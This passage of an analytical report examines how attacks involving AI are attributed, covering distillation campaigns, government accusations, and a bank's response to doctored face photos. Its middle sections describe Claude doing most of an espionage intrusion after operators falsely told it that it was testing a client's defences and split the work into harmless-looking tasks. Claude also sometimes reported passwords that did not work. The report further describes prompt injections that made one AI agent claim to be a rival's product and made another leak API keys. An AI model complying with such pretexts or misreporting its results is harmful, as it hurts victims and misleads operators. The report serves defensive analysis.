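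Attackers who persist give investigators more chances to find such mistakes. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave biologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The platform's developer returned within days and was soon using new accounts under new identities. Anthropic says the renewed activity clarified its earlier findings, including that the developer was using more permissive models for prompts that Claude would refuse.

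The sponsor was the hardest to identify. The published evidence on the distillation campaigns supports claims about companies at most. It does not show that a government ordered or paid for the work. In one of the biology cases, Anthropic learned that a toxin researcher's work was part of a state-supported programme from information the researcher had shared with Claude. Analysing the researcher's technique would not have revealed this.

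These cases, like the face-recognition frauds, include only attackers who were caught. A laboratory that stripped identifying details from its requests, or bought all its transcripts through several intermediaries, might appear in a provider's records only as a high-volume reseller.

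## How well public accusations are supported

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models on an industrial scale. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, they added that the Chinese government probably knew. The public has only the evidence an accuser chooses to publish, whereas Anthropic can check its own attributions against its logs.

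An accusation of this kind contains several claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- **These accounts acted together.** A provider's logs can show this through shared payments, synchronised timing or identical text.
- **This company ran them.** This needs a link to someone outside the logs, such as metadata that matches a member of staff.
- **The company trained its model on the answers.** The logs show only that someone collected the answers. As Nolan (2025) wrote of OpenAI's early suspicions about DeepSeek, proving the rest could be difficult without the company's internal data.
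- **The state knew.** This needs evidence from inside or close to the government, such as an intercepted message or an informant.

Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that the accounts acted together. If they did, the analyst is 90% sure that the company ran them, and if it did, 60% sure that the government knew. The chance that all three claims are true is only about 51%.

### What the agencies claim about each company

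The table draws on the advisory's attribution section and on SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which describes the advisory's later sections.

| Company | What it copied, and when | Purpose | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 12 Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, late 2024 to mid-2025 | To train R1 and V3 | Asked models to write out their reasoning step by step |
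| Moonshot AI | 18 listed models, since at least mid-2025 | To train Kimi K2 and K3 | Wanted skills such as mathematics and software engineering |
| Alibaba | Claude models and GPT-5, late 2025 | To improve Qwen | Wanted skills such as customer service dialogue |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models, late 2025 | To improve M2 | Switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 models, late 2025 to early 2026 | To improve Step 4 | Spread its work across pools of employee accounts |
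| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by mid-2026 | To develop step-by-step reasoning | Collected billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process |

Most of these details describe what someone did without explaining how the agencies know who did it. Any company that wanted to copy a reasoning model would ask it to write out its reasoning, so such requests do little to identify the attacker. The agencies also mention accounts with similar registration and payment details, and up to millions of queries on a single topic. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that heavy business use can produce some of the same signals, so the volume proves little by itself.

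Two details would point more directly to a company. If the agencies know that StepFun's employees held the accounts, that is good evidence against StepFun. The agencies also say that MiniMax used prompt injection to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, that it was a MiniMax product. Few people outside MiniMax would have a reason to write such a prompt, although someone trying to frame the company could.

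### Dates that do not fit

According to the advisory, DeepSeek copied the 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed:

| Listed model | Public release | Available before R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
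| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", neither of which is the exact name of an OpenAI model. The first could mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. The second is presumably GPT-4.1 nano, also from April 2025. At least nine of the 12 models therefore came out too late to help train the original R1.

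DeepSeek's reuse of model names can explain part of the mismatch. It kept the names R1 and V3 for updated versions, including an R1 update in May 2025 and a V3 update that August, and the newer models could have helped train those updates. But this does not explain how DeepSeek could have copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. Either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies say, or their list includes models from a different period.

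The dates also weaken the agencies' argument about cost. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have supplied data for that model, so the criticism may still be right, but most of the models on the list are irrelevant to it.

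The entries for other companies contain similar problems. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro came out that November. The agencies may mean a later version of M2. Moonshot's 18 entries include one Google image model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and under its nickname, Nano Banana. They also include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so Moonshot would not have needed a false account to copy it.

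The agencies' most serious charge against Moonshot, that K3 used data from Anthropic's Fable 5, passes the same test. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates a restriction on Fable 5 to 12 June, so the model existed at least 34 days before Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. That is a short time to collect data and train on it, but it is possible.

These errors are a reason to trust the details of the agencies' summary less, and the summary is all the public has. None of the errors shows that a company is innocent, since the agencies may have summarised good intelligence carelessly.

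### What "likely" awareness means

Intelligence Community Directive 203, a writing standard for US intelligence analysts, defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%. If the agencies used the word in this sense, they accept a 20% to 45% chance that the Chinese government did not know. SecureWorld observes that the agencies present the government's awareness as an inference and offer no direct evidence that it directed or coordinated the campaigns.

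A claim of "awareness" is also weak unless the agencies say when officials became aware. Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026, so any official who followed the news knew of the allegations by then. If officials knew in late 2024, before any public accusation, that would suggest a much closer relationship with the companies. The advisory's summary doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

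Others have used stronger language. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as tacitly encouraged, but not directed, by leaders in Beijing. A House committee went further in April and called the conduct "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The government would be something like a sponsor only if it encouraged or directed the campaign, not if it merely knew about it.

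The White House had made a broader accusation on 23 April 2026, in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, its head of science and technology policy. Kratsios described coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, and promised to share information about them with American companies. ASIS International reports that the memorandum singled out China among other foreign actors. The ASIS headline and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) both name "China" as the accused, which could mean the state or businesses based there.

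In July, Kratsios made a more specific charge on X. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", he wrote, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). He did not describe the information in that sentence.

### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry says the allegations have no factual or legal basis. It calls distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, and says American companies' own reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It accuses the United States of double standards and of using its security agencies to protect a few companies from competition.

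The ministry had taken a similar position in July, after the charge against Moonshot. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true, but whether distillation is common has little bearing on whether these companies did it.

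The agencies and Anthropic accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to its use through fraudulent accounts and against the providers' terms, so the argument that distillation is ordinary does not answer their complaint about access either. Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to download and build on, so an American company that distils one of them may be doing what the model's developer allows.

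The ministry has a better argument about those terms. It calls broad geographic restrictions unfair and suspects that the accusations are meant to lend them official support. Breaking a company's terms of use is not automatically a crime or an attack on national security. How seriously to treat a violation is a legal and political question that better attribution wouldn't settle. Forged identities and stolen payment cards are harder to defend as normal business, and the ministry does not mention them in its reply or address the claim that the government knew.

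None of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. Innocent companies may also stay silent on their lawyers' advice, so this is very weak evidence of guilt.

DeepSeek had already denied part of the charge. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers said R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs. DeepSeek also says it trained V3's base model, the version before fine-tuning, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. But according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

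If so, a DeepSeek model could have learned to sound like ChatGPT without DeepSeek sending OpenAI a request, so similar wording is poor evidence of a distillation campaign. However, the statement about web pages covers only the base model, not the data DeepSeek used in later training.

### Standards for judging an accusation

A careful accuser says how confident it is in each claim. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that it had linked each of the campaigns it reported in February to a particular laboratory. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI judged that a different set of accounts probably supported the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but said it could not establish which institution the operators belonged to. Stating this limit lets readers accept the first conclusion without attributing the accounts to a particular institution.

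Agreement between accusers counts for more if they have separate evidence. According to SecureWorld, the advisory mentions MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and DeepSeek's requests for step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic had published both details in February. If the agencies took them from Anthropic, the advisory does not independently confirm them. Other parts of the advisory may rest on independent sources, because the agencies can intercept communications and recruit informants, which Anthropic cannot.

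Published indicators let outsiders check some of an accuser's work. In August, the FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force (2026) issued an advisory with indicators of compromise and details of the infrastructure used by another group of China-linked hackers. A company can search its own logs for such indicators. A match would show that the same infrastructure had reached its systems, but it would not prove who controlled that infrastructure.

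On 30 September, OpenAI accused people working for Moonshot without giving technical evidence or reasoning, as Johnson observed for CyberScoop. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". This is plausible. If Anthropic had published the exact text that Alibaba's software added to each request, for example, Alibaba could have removed it the same day. But while OpenAI keeps its evidence secret, the public cannot tell whether the attribution is well supported. An independent investigator with access to the evidence could check this without revealing it to the attackers.

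Accusers may also benefit from being believed. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it argued in its February announcement that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on advanced chips. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Anthropic has called on the US government to help protect it from Alibaba and other Chinese technology companies. The US government is competing with China over AI and issued the April memorandum and the September advisory shortly before planned talks between Presidents Trump and Xi.

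A commercial or political motive can make an accusation less informative, though not necessarily false. Suppose an accuser would speak up in 90% of cases where the charge is true and 10% of cases where it is false. The accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 9. If a motive raises the 10% to 45%, the ratio falls to 2. The same caution applies to denials by the Chinese government and the accused companies, which would probably deny a charge whether or not it was true.

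| Standard | Anthropic, February | OpenAI, September | US agencies, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | High, for all three laboratories | Names Moonshot for a core cluster and calls the rest unclear | States the companies' role as fact and the government's awareness as likely |
| Independent sources | Industry partners in some cases | None cited | Possibly their own intelligence, but some details match Anthropic's |
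| Published evidence | Types of evidence, without the underlying data | None for the link to Moonshot | Behaviour and lists of models, some with dates that do not fit |
| Interests | Competes with the accused and supports export controls | Competes with the accused | Competes with China over AI |

The case against DeepSeek has the widest support. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek employees of getting around its restrictions, and Anthropic traced accounts on its own platform to DeepSeek researchers. Microsoft's and OpenAI's findings may overlap, because the two companies are close partners and were describing the same service, but Anthropic's logs are a separate source.

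StepFun is not among the laboratories that Anthropic accused in February, June or September. The agencies must therefore have learned about it elsewhere, perhaps from their own intelligence or from a company's private report. This makes it less likely that they were simply repeating Anthropic's accusations, but it also means that they are the public's only source for the charge.

The US government could punish these companies without having proved its case. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to it, if there is "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatens national security or foreign policy interests. The department needs specific facts, but the threshold is relatively low.

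## Whether technical skill still shows who is attacking

A custom-built attack is strong evidence of a well-resourced attacker only if ordinary attackers rarely build their own tools. AI models that write code could make custom tools common among ordinary attackers, which would make this evidence much weaker.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see how attackers use Claude. The evidence is about people who use a model to break into computer networks, so it applies only indirectly to attacks against a model.

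### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers included only the banned accounts with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. They summarised what each account had done and extracted the techniques, which gave 13,873 actions covering all 14 of the catalogue's tactics.

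They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, by adding up three parts:

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical sophistication, other intelligence about the attacker, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model could contribute to the harm, and the interface used |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences |

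Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, so that someone who built working malware but had no known victim would still get a high score. The score therefore measures how much concern a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Claude graded each account's technical sophistication from its prompts and use of tools. One criterion was whether the tools were bespoke or commodity, so the study comes close to testing the rule that a bespoke attack signals a more dangerous adversary. The correlation between sophistication and the rest of the score was only 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sophistication therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

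The number of techniques was just as poor a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. The median account used 16 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Skill made little difference to the number. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

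Guru and colleagues also report that removing sophistication from the score left the six riskiest accounts in the same order. The unchanged order is weak evidence, because sophistication was only one of several items in a part of the score worth 35 points, so removing it could not have changed the ranking much. The correlation of 0.28 may also be an underestimate. An expert who types short instructions and leaves the details to Claude could look like a beginner, and random grading errors of this kind push a correlation towards zero. The grade also combines tooling with the operator's skill and other criteria, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of custom tools.

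### What the riskiest accounts did differently

Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. Two-thirds of them (560) used it to develop malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts, and lateral movement distinguished risky accounts better than any other technique. Several other techniques used after breaking in, such as copying stored passwords, were three to five times as common among the riskiest accounts as in the whole group. Phishing was about equally common among the most and least risky accounts.

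Part of this pattern follows from how the score works. Guru and colleagues say it gives the most weight to lateral movement and similar techniques, so an account that used them would tend to score higher. The weighting is sensible, but the pattern is not independent evidence that these accounts did more harm.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as attackers moving towards live operations without becoming more skilled, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The mix of techniques changed far less than the scores. Account discovery, in which an intruder lists a network's user accounts, rose by 8.9% and phishing fell by 8.6%, while the median number of techniques stayed at 16.

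The jump may have at least two other causes. The score includes what the model can contribute, so a more capable Claude might raise the score of someone making the same requests as before. And if many accounts were just below the cut-off for medium risk, a small increase would have moved them above it. The rise is better evidence of more worrying misuse of Claude than of how much the attackers themselves changed.

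Guru and colleagues expect the techniques to become less informative as more attackers adopt them. They think the lasting difference will be the scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. Their main example is an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

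The group had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. An operator entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The operators had told Claude it was helping a security company test its defences. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence.

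In one intrusion, Claude used a flaw in a public web server to send commands into the victim's internal cloud systems. It found keys and access tokens there and used them to reach other machines.

People still chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to attacking and decided what to steal. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. Once the group had what it wanted, it seems to have handed its access to other teams for longer operations.

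GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, and dozens of medium-risk accounts in the study used similar numbers. Its tools were mostly open-source network scanners, password crackers and other standard security programs, and most of the custom work went into connecting them to Claude.

A victim would have seen the scanners and password crackers but not the framework that controlled them, and could easily have classified the attack as one that used only off-the-shelf tools. The speed of the requests might have been the best clue that something unusual was generating them.

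The group still needed skill. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the framework was the hardest part and took a lot of human work. He estimated that without the framework, the operation would have needed a team of about ten people.

### The evidence against GTG-1002

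Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but it published no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that this left defenders with nothing to act on, and said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and detectable with existing defences. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had stepped in.

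The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected similar complaints and pointed to a better-documented precedent. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity had published indicators for another group with suspected links to China. Volexity inferred the group's use of language models from its nonsensical decisions, the pace of its work and the variety of its campaigns.

Other experts thought Anthropic had played down the human role, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Anthropic first wrote that the attack made "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is too fast for a person typing, but an ordinary script can easily reach it, so it is little evidence of how advanced the automation was.

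The attribution to China had critics too. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model whose developer was likely to notice, and suggested that the group wanted publicity. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta had released such models, so both companies had an interest in the argument. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

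Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and laboratories that had agreements to exchange them. He told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked from about nine to six, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

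Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, gave Congress a similar account in December 2025, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). His technical evidence came from the network the group used to hide its access to Claude.

The overlap in infrastructure is probably the strongest of these clues, but the public cannot check it. The working hours fit many people in the same time zone and are easy to fake. The holiday is hard to identify, because China's official calendar for 2025 had no public holiday in September. The accounts may have been active before the confirmed attacks, or Klein and Graham may have meant a minor observance. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* describes the group as having a "likely China nexus", but it takes its list of techniques from Anthropic's report, so it adds little independent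 support.

Saade's puzzle looks less strange a year later, since other states' hackers also seem to choose commercial AI. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) reports that groups aligned with Russia and North Korea used it in the first half of 2026.

The group's tools would have been a poor guide to its identity whether or not Anthropic is right that it was a state group. Either a state group worked mainly with software that anyone can download, or someone else ran an operation that looked like a state's.

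### The claim that skill no longer identifies the attacker

For decades, investigators took sophisticated operations as a sign of a state and crude ones as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals, as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". It based this on cases in which very different attackers ran similar campaigns with the help of AI:

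| Attacker | What they did with AI | What Anthropic learned about them |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage operator | Automatically rebuilt malware whenever a security product detected it | Spoke Russian, used the handle "JackPoterz", and targeted Ukrainian and other European governments |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group | Copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours | Shared methods and aims; one spoke French, used known aliases and exposed a server's address |
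| Chinese-speaking group | Found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month | Probably lived in Changsha; two were undergraduates, one of whom had worked as an intern at a security company |
| Lone hacktivist | Exploited an undocumented WordPress flaw on at least four websites | Spoke French and targeted European political parties and related organisations |

Anthropic says its findings on the Russian operator are consistent with public reporting that links the activity to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The right-hand column contains the same kinds of clue that identified "cpyy" and some members of Storm-2139. Anthropic no longer relied on skill as a signal but could still attribute the attacks, at least in part, by language, handles, targets and mistakes.

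One ShinyHunters affiliate automated an attack and still made a lot of careless mistakes. This person ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys, but left a proxy server's login details in the code and exposed the tokens that controlled several Telegram bots.

According to Anthropic, the main difference between state and criminal attackers is now their intent. Targets are the most visible evidence of intent but can be ambiguous. The Chinese-speaking group scanned foreign government networks, which suggests espionage for a state, yet Anthropic says its members concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims in China. An analyst who saw only the scanning or only the intrusions would probably misjudge the group.

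### How far the claim holds

Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found, and says they are not typical. The cases show that a criminal or a lone activist can now run a campaign that would once have suggested a large team, but not how often this happens, which the bank needs to know for its estimate.

The cases are also weaker evidence that unskilled people can do this work. The hacktivist built a custom scanner and used Claude to develop both the WordPress attack and a system for testing it. One of the students was interviewing for a job in offensive security. These people may already have been good programmers, in which case AI mainly replaced the teammates they would otherwise have needed.

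Other companies have reached similar conclusions. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Google sees both criminals and state-sponsored groups using AI to automate and scale up their attacks. *NSA official turned founder* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a lone attacker who used AI agents to break into seven South Korean lenders. Kaplan runs a security company and Google sells security services, so both benefit if customers take the threat seriously. But Google observes attackers itself and does not depend on Anthropic's logs.

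"Stopped being" also wrongly implies that sophistication was once a reliable sign of who was attacking. The Belfer Center paper and Guerrero-Saade had both criticised it as a measure well before AI agents could run an intrusion. Equation, for example, used simple tools when they were enough, so simple tools did not rule out a skilled attacker. AI has probably made this already weak signal less reliable.

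The 832 accounts have a further limitation, which is that Anthropic caught all of them. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model. Of the 100 skilled ones, 50 are dangerous, and of the 900 unskilled ones, 90 are. A skilled attacker is then five times as likely to be dangerous as an unskilled one. Now suppose the company catches 80% of most attackers but only 10% of those who are both skilled and dangerous, because they hide well:

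| | Skilled | Unskilled |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 100, of whom 50 (50%) are dangerous | 900, of whom 90 (10%) are dangerous |
| Attackers caught | 45, of whom 5 (11%) are dangerous | 720, of whom 72 (10%) are dangerous |

In the company's records, skill would seem to make almost no difference. The figures are invented, and nobody knows how many skilled attackers Anthropic misses. Some of them may avoid commercial models and run their own, as Saade would have expected of a Chinese state group. The study's low correlation is therefore good evidence about attackers who misuse Claude and get caught, but weaker evidence about the attackers a ministry would worry about.

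### From attacks on networks to attacks on models

The Anthropic case closest to an attack on a model involves a Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, that had previously broken into hotel booking platforms. The group used prompt injection to make an AI company's automated testing system reveal the company's API keys. It then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, adapting the same method slightly to each target.

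These attacks fall between off-the-shelf and custom-built. A few years ago, an analyst might have attributed 30 adapted attacks in four days to a large team. When AI agents do the scanning and testing, adapting an attack to each victim takes little effort, so analysts can infer less about the attacker's resources from the adaptation.

The Chinese-speaking group's agents wrote code to exploit a suspected flaw, tried it on a laboratory copy of the product and revised it until it worked. AI agents could plausibly build attacks on image classifiers in a similar way. Someone attacking the bank's face-matching model could have an agent test and revise the attack on a surrogate model. This work is well suited to automation because the agent would get a clear measure of success after each attempt.

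The surrogate would be the weak point, because nobody sells copies of the bank's model, whereas an attacker can buy the same firewall a company uses and test attacks on it at home. An attack that works on the surrogate may fail on the real model, and the agent can find out only by trying it there. Unless the attacker has inside information, the failed attempts may end up in the bank's logs.

GTG-50020 could also pass identity checks without fooling a model. It sent victims to fake verification sites that relayed a real company's identity check. When a victim completed the check, the group captured the documents and the verified session. A bank that examined the photograph for perturbations would find none, because the photograph was a genuine picture of a real person.

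### What remains hard to get

A capability that points to a strong attacker one year may be freely available the next. In November 2025, Klein considered the framework the hardest part of GTG-1002's operation. By September 2026, free programs such as PentAGI reproduced much of that scaffolding, and several of the groups in Anthropic's report used these programs or derivatives of them.

Computing power has also become a weaker sign of an attacker's wealth. The hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, so other people paid for the AI. Using those keys also helped hide the hacktivist's identity. Money still matters for things that are harder to steal, such as staff who can use what the agents collect.

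Access to the strongest models remains scarce. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and all of them failed. An attack that clearly exceeded what public models can do would therefore suggest unusual access or unusual human skill. Analysts would have to keep updating their estimate of what public models can do as developers release better ones.

Attackers will probably need knowledge of the target for longer than they need technical skill. The Russian espionage operator broke into at least three companies that manage hotel Wi-Fi, then combined guest records with data from guests' devices to identify people connected with Ukraine. AI did much of the labour, but someone had to know which people mattered and why a hotel was a good place to find them. Similarly, an attack that depended on unpublished details of the bank's model would still suggest an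 informant or an earlier break-in, even if an AI agent could easily write the code.

Maintaining access takes less human effort with AI, because agents can renew stolen access tokens and watch for signs of detection while the attackers sleep. But attackers who hold access for months without earning anything from it still need money to pay the people involved. One ShinyHunters breach went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, and the group's affiliates typically demand payment soon afterwards. GTG-1002, by contrast, seems to have passed its access to teams that would stay longer.

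If the bank's forty false accounts stay quiet for months instead of being used for quick fraud, that is only weak evidence that a state is behind them. GTG-50020, which is after money, also stockpiled verified accounts for later operations.

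## How a high-threat organisation should respond when attribution is uncertain

The bank has to act on the forty photographs before it knows who made them, and it may never find out. Analysts who investigate network intrusions often work this way. For *Expert Insights into Advanced Persistent Threats*, Saha, Mattei and colleagues interviewed 15 of them about sustained, targeted campaigns and found that they typically cared more about what an attacker was likely to do next than about who the attacker was.

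All 15 had at least five years' experience. Five worked for companies that manage other organisations' security, five for security companies, three on internal security teams at technology, financial or healthcare institutions, and two in security research and advocacy. The sample is small and mostly American and European. Saha and colleagues warn that the number of people who made a point doesn't measure how common it is.

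The analysts said they begin attribution by deciding whether an attack is generic or part of a targeted campaign. If it is targeted, they work out the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures, and motives. They try to identify the country behind it last, if at all. Seven analysts stressed that a victim's first concern is the full extent of the incident. One said that clients "just want a warm, fuzzy feeling" that the attackers are gone.

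At the first stage, analysts mainly look for stealth, movement between machines, and several coordinated steps. Custom tools are not among these main signs, and seven analysts said that capable attackers blend in by using what is already on the victim's systems. Custom malware becomes useful later, when analysts are trying to identify a group. One analyst said that custom malware leaves a distinctive trace if its makers have never shared it, but also described a single company that wrote malware for about ten Chinese groups.

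To tell whether an attack is targeted, the same analyst can check how many other customers of their email-filtering company received the same message. If a thousand did, the message was probably not aimed at anyone in particular. The bank could similarly ask the supplier of its face-matching model whether other customers have received photographs like the forty. It might learn more this way about whether the attack was designed specifically for it than by studying the pixels for a week.

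An attacker's identity matters most when it predicts behaviour. The analyst imagined defending a Ukrainian network against two intruders, one Russian and one Chinese. The analyst would stop the Russian intruder first, because it would probably go straight for the server that controls the network's accounts and then wipe everything, while the Chinese intruder might stay hidden for longer. This reasoning is sound if the attribution is right, but when attribution is uncertain, the defender should still protect that server first, because losing it would be disastrous whoever the intruder was.

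### Which decisions need which level of attribution

| Decision | Attribution it needs | What the bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | None | Freeze the forty accounts |
| Tailored defences | Method | Train the model on similar perturbations and limit near-identical uploads |
| Network-wide ban | Operator, or strong evidence that one operation runs the accounts | Close other accounts opened from the same devices |
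| Legal action or a public accusation | Organisation, or named individuals | Sue, or give the evidence to the police |
| Diplomatic action | Sponsor | Give the evidence to the government, which decides |

The level of attribution matters less for defence than it might seem. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, a defence designed around an inferred attacker often achieved most of the possible benefit even when the inference was poor. In the July campaign, Johnson reports, the attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked OpenAI's model to decrypt it in another. OpenAI fixed the bug that allowed this, and the fix works against anyone who uses the method, including the users OpenAI could not link to Moonshot.

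Legal action can begin before the evidence is complete. Microsoft sued ten people in the Storm-2139 case without knowing their names, and a court order then helped it gather more evidence. A public accusation is harder to take back. One analyst told Saha and colleagues that naming a country requires extreme caution because the implications are greater.

The standard of proof should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If a bank wrongly freezes an account for a day, it can apologise and reopen it. If it wrongly closes the account permanently and reports the customer to other banks, the customer may struggle to get a new one. An early warning needs much less evidence than a freeze or a closure. For example, one analyst's team takes an incident more seriously when the team has even low confidence that an advanced group is targeting the organisation.

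### Records to keep

An investigation depends on records that the bank may routinely delete. Before it changes anything, it should save:

- each photograph exactly as it arrived, before compression or resizing, and the original if anyone can find it
- the full sequence of uploads, including failed attempts, with exact times and the model's responses
- the links between accounts, such as shared devices, addresses, phone numbers and payment details
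- the version of the model, its acceptance threshold and the software that processed the upload

The untouched files and the originals give an analyst the best chance of recovering the perturbation, and the failed attempts may show whether the attacker practised on the bank's model. The analyst also needs the old version of the model to check whether a photograph fooled it or an ordinary fault caused the error.

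Organisations often delete their logs too soon. One analyst told Saha and colleagues that when a team catches an advanced group, it often finds that the group was already studying the network six or eight months earlier. A company that keeps its logs for 30 days would have no record of that early activity. The analyst also writes down low-confidence indicators in case they appear again, which takes almost no effort.

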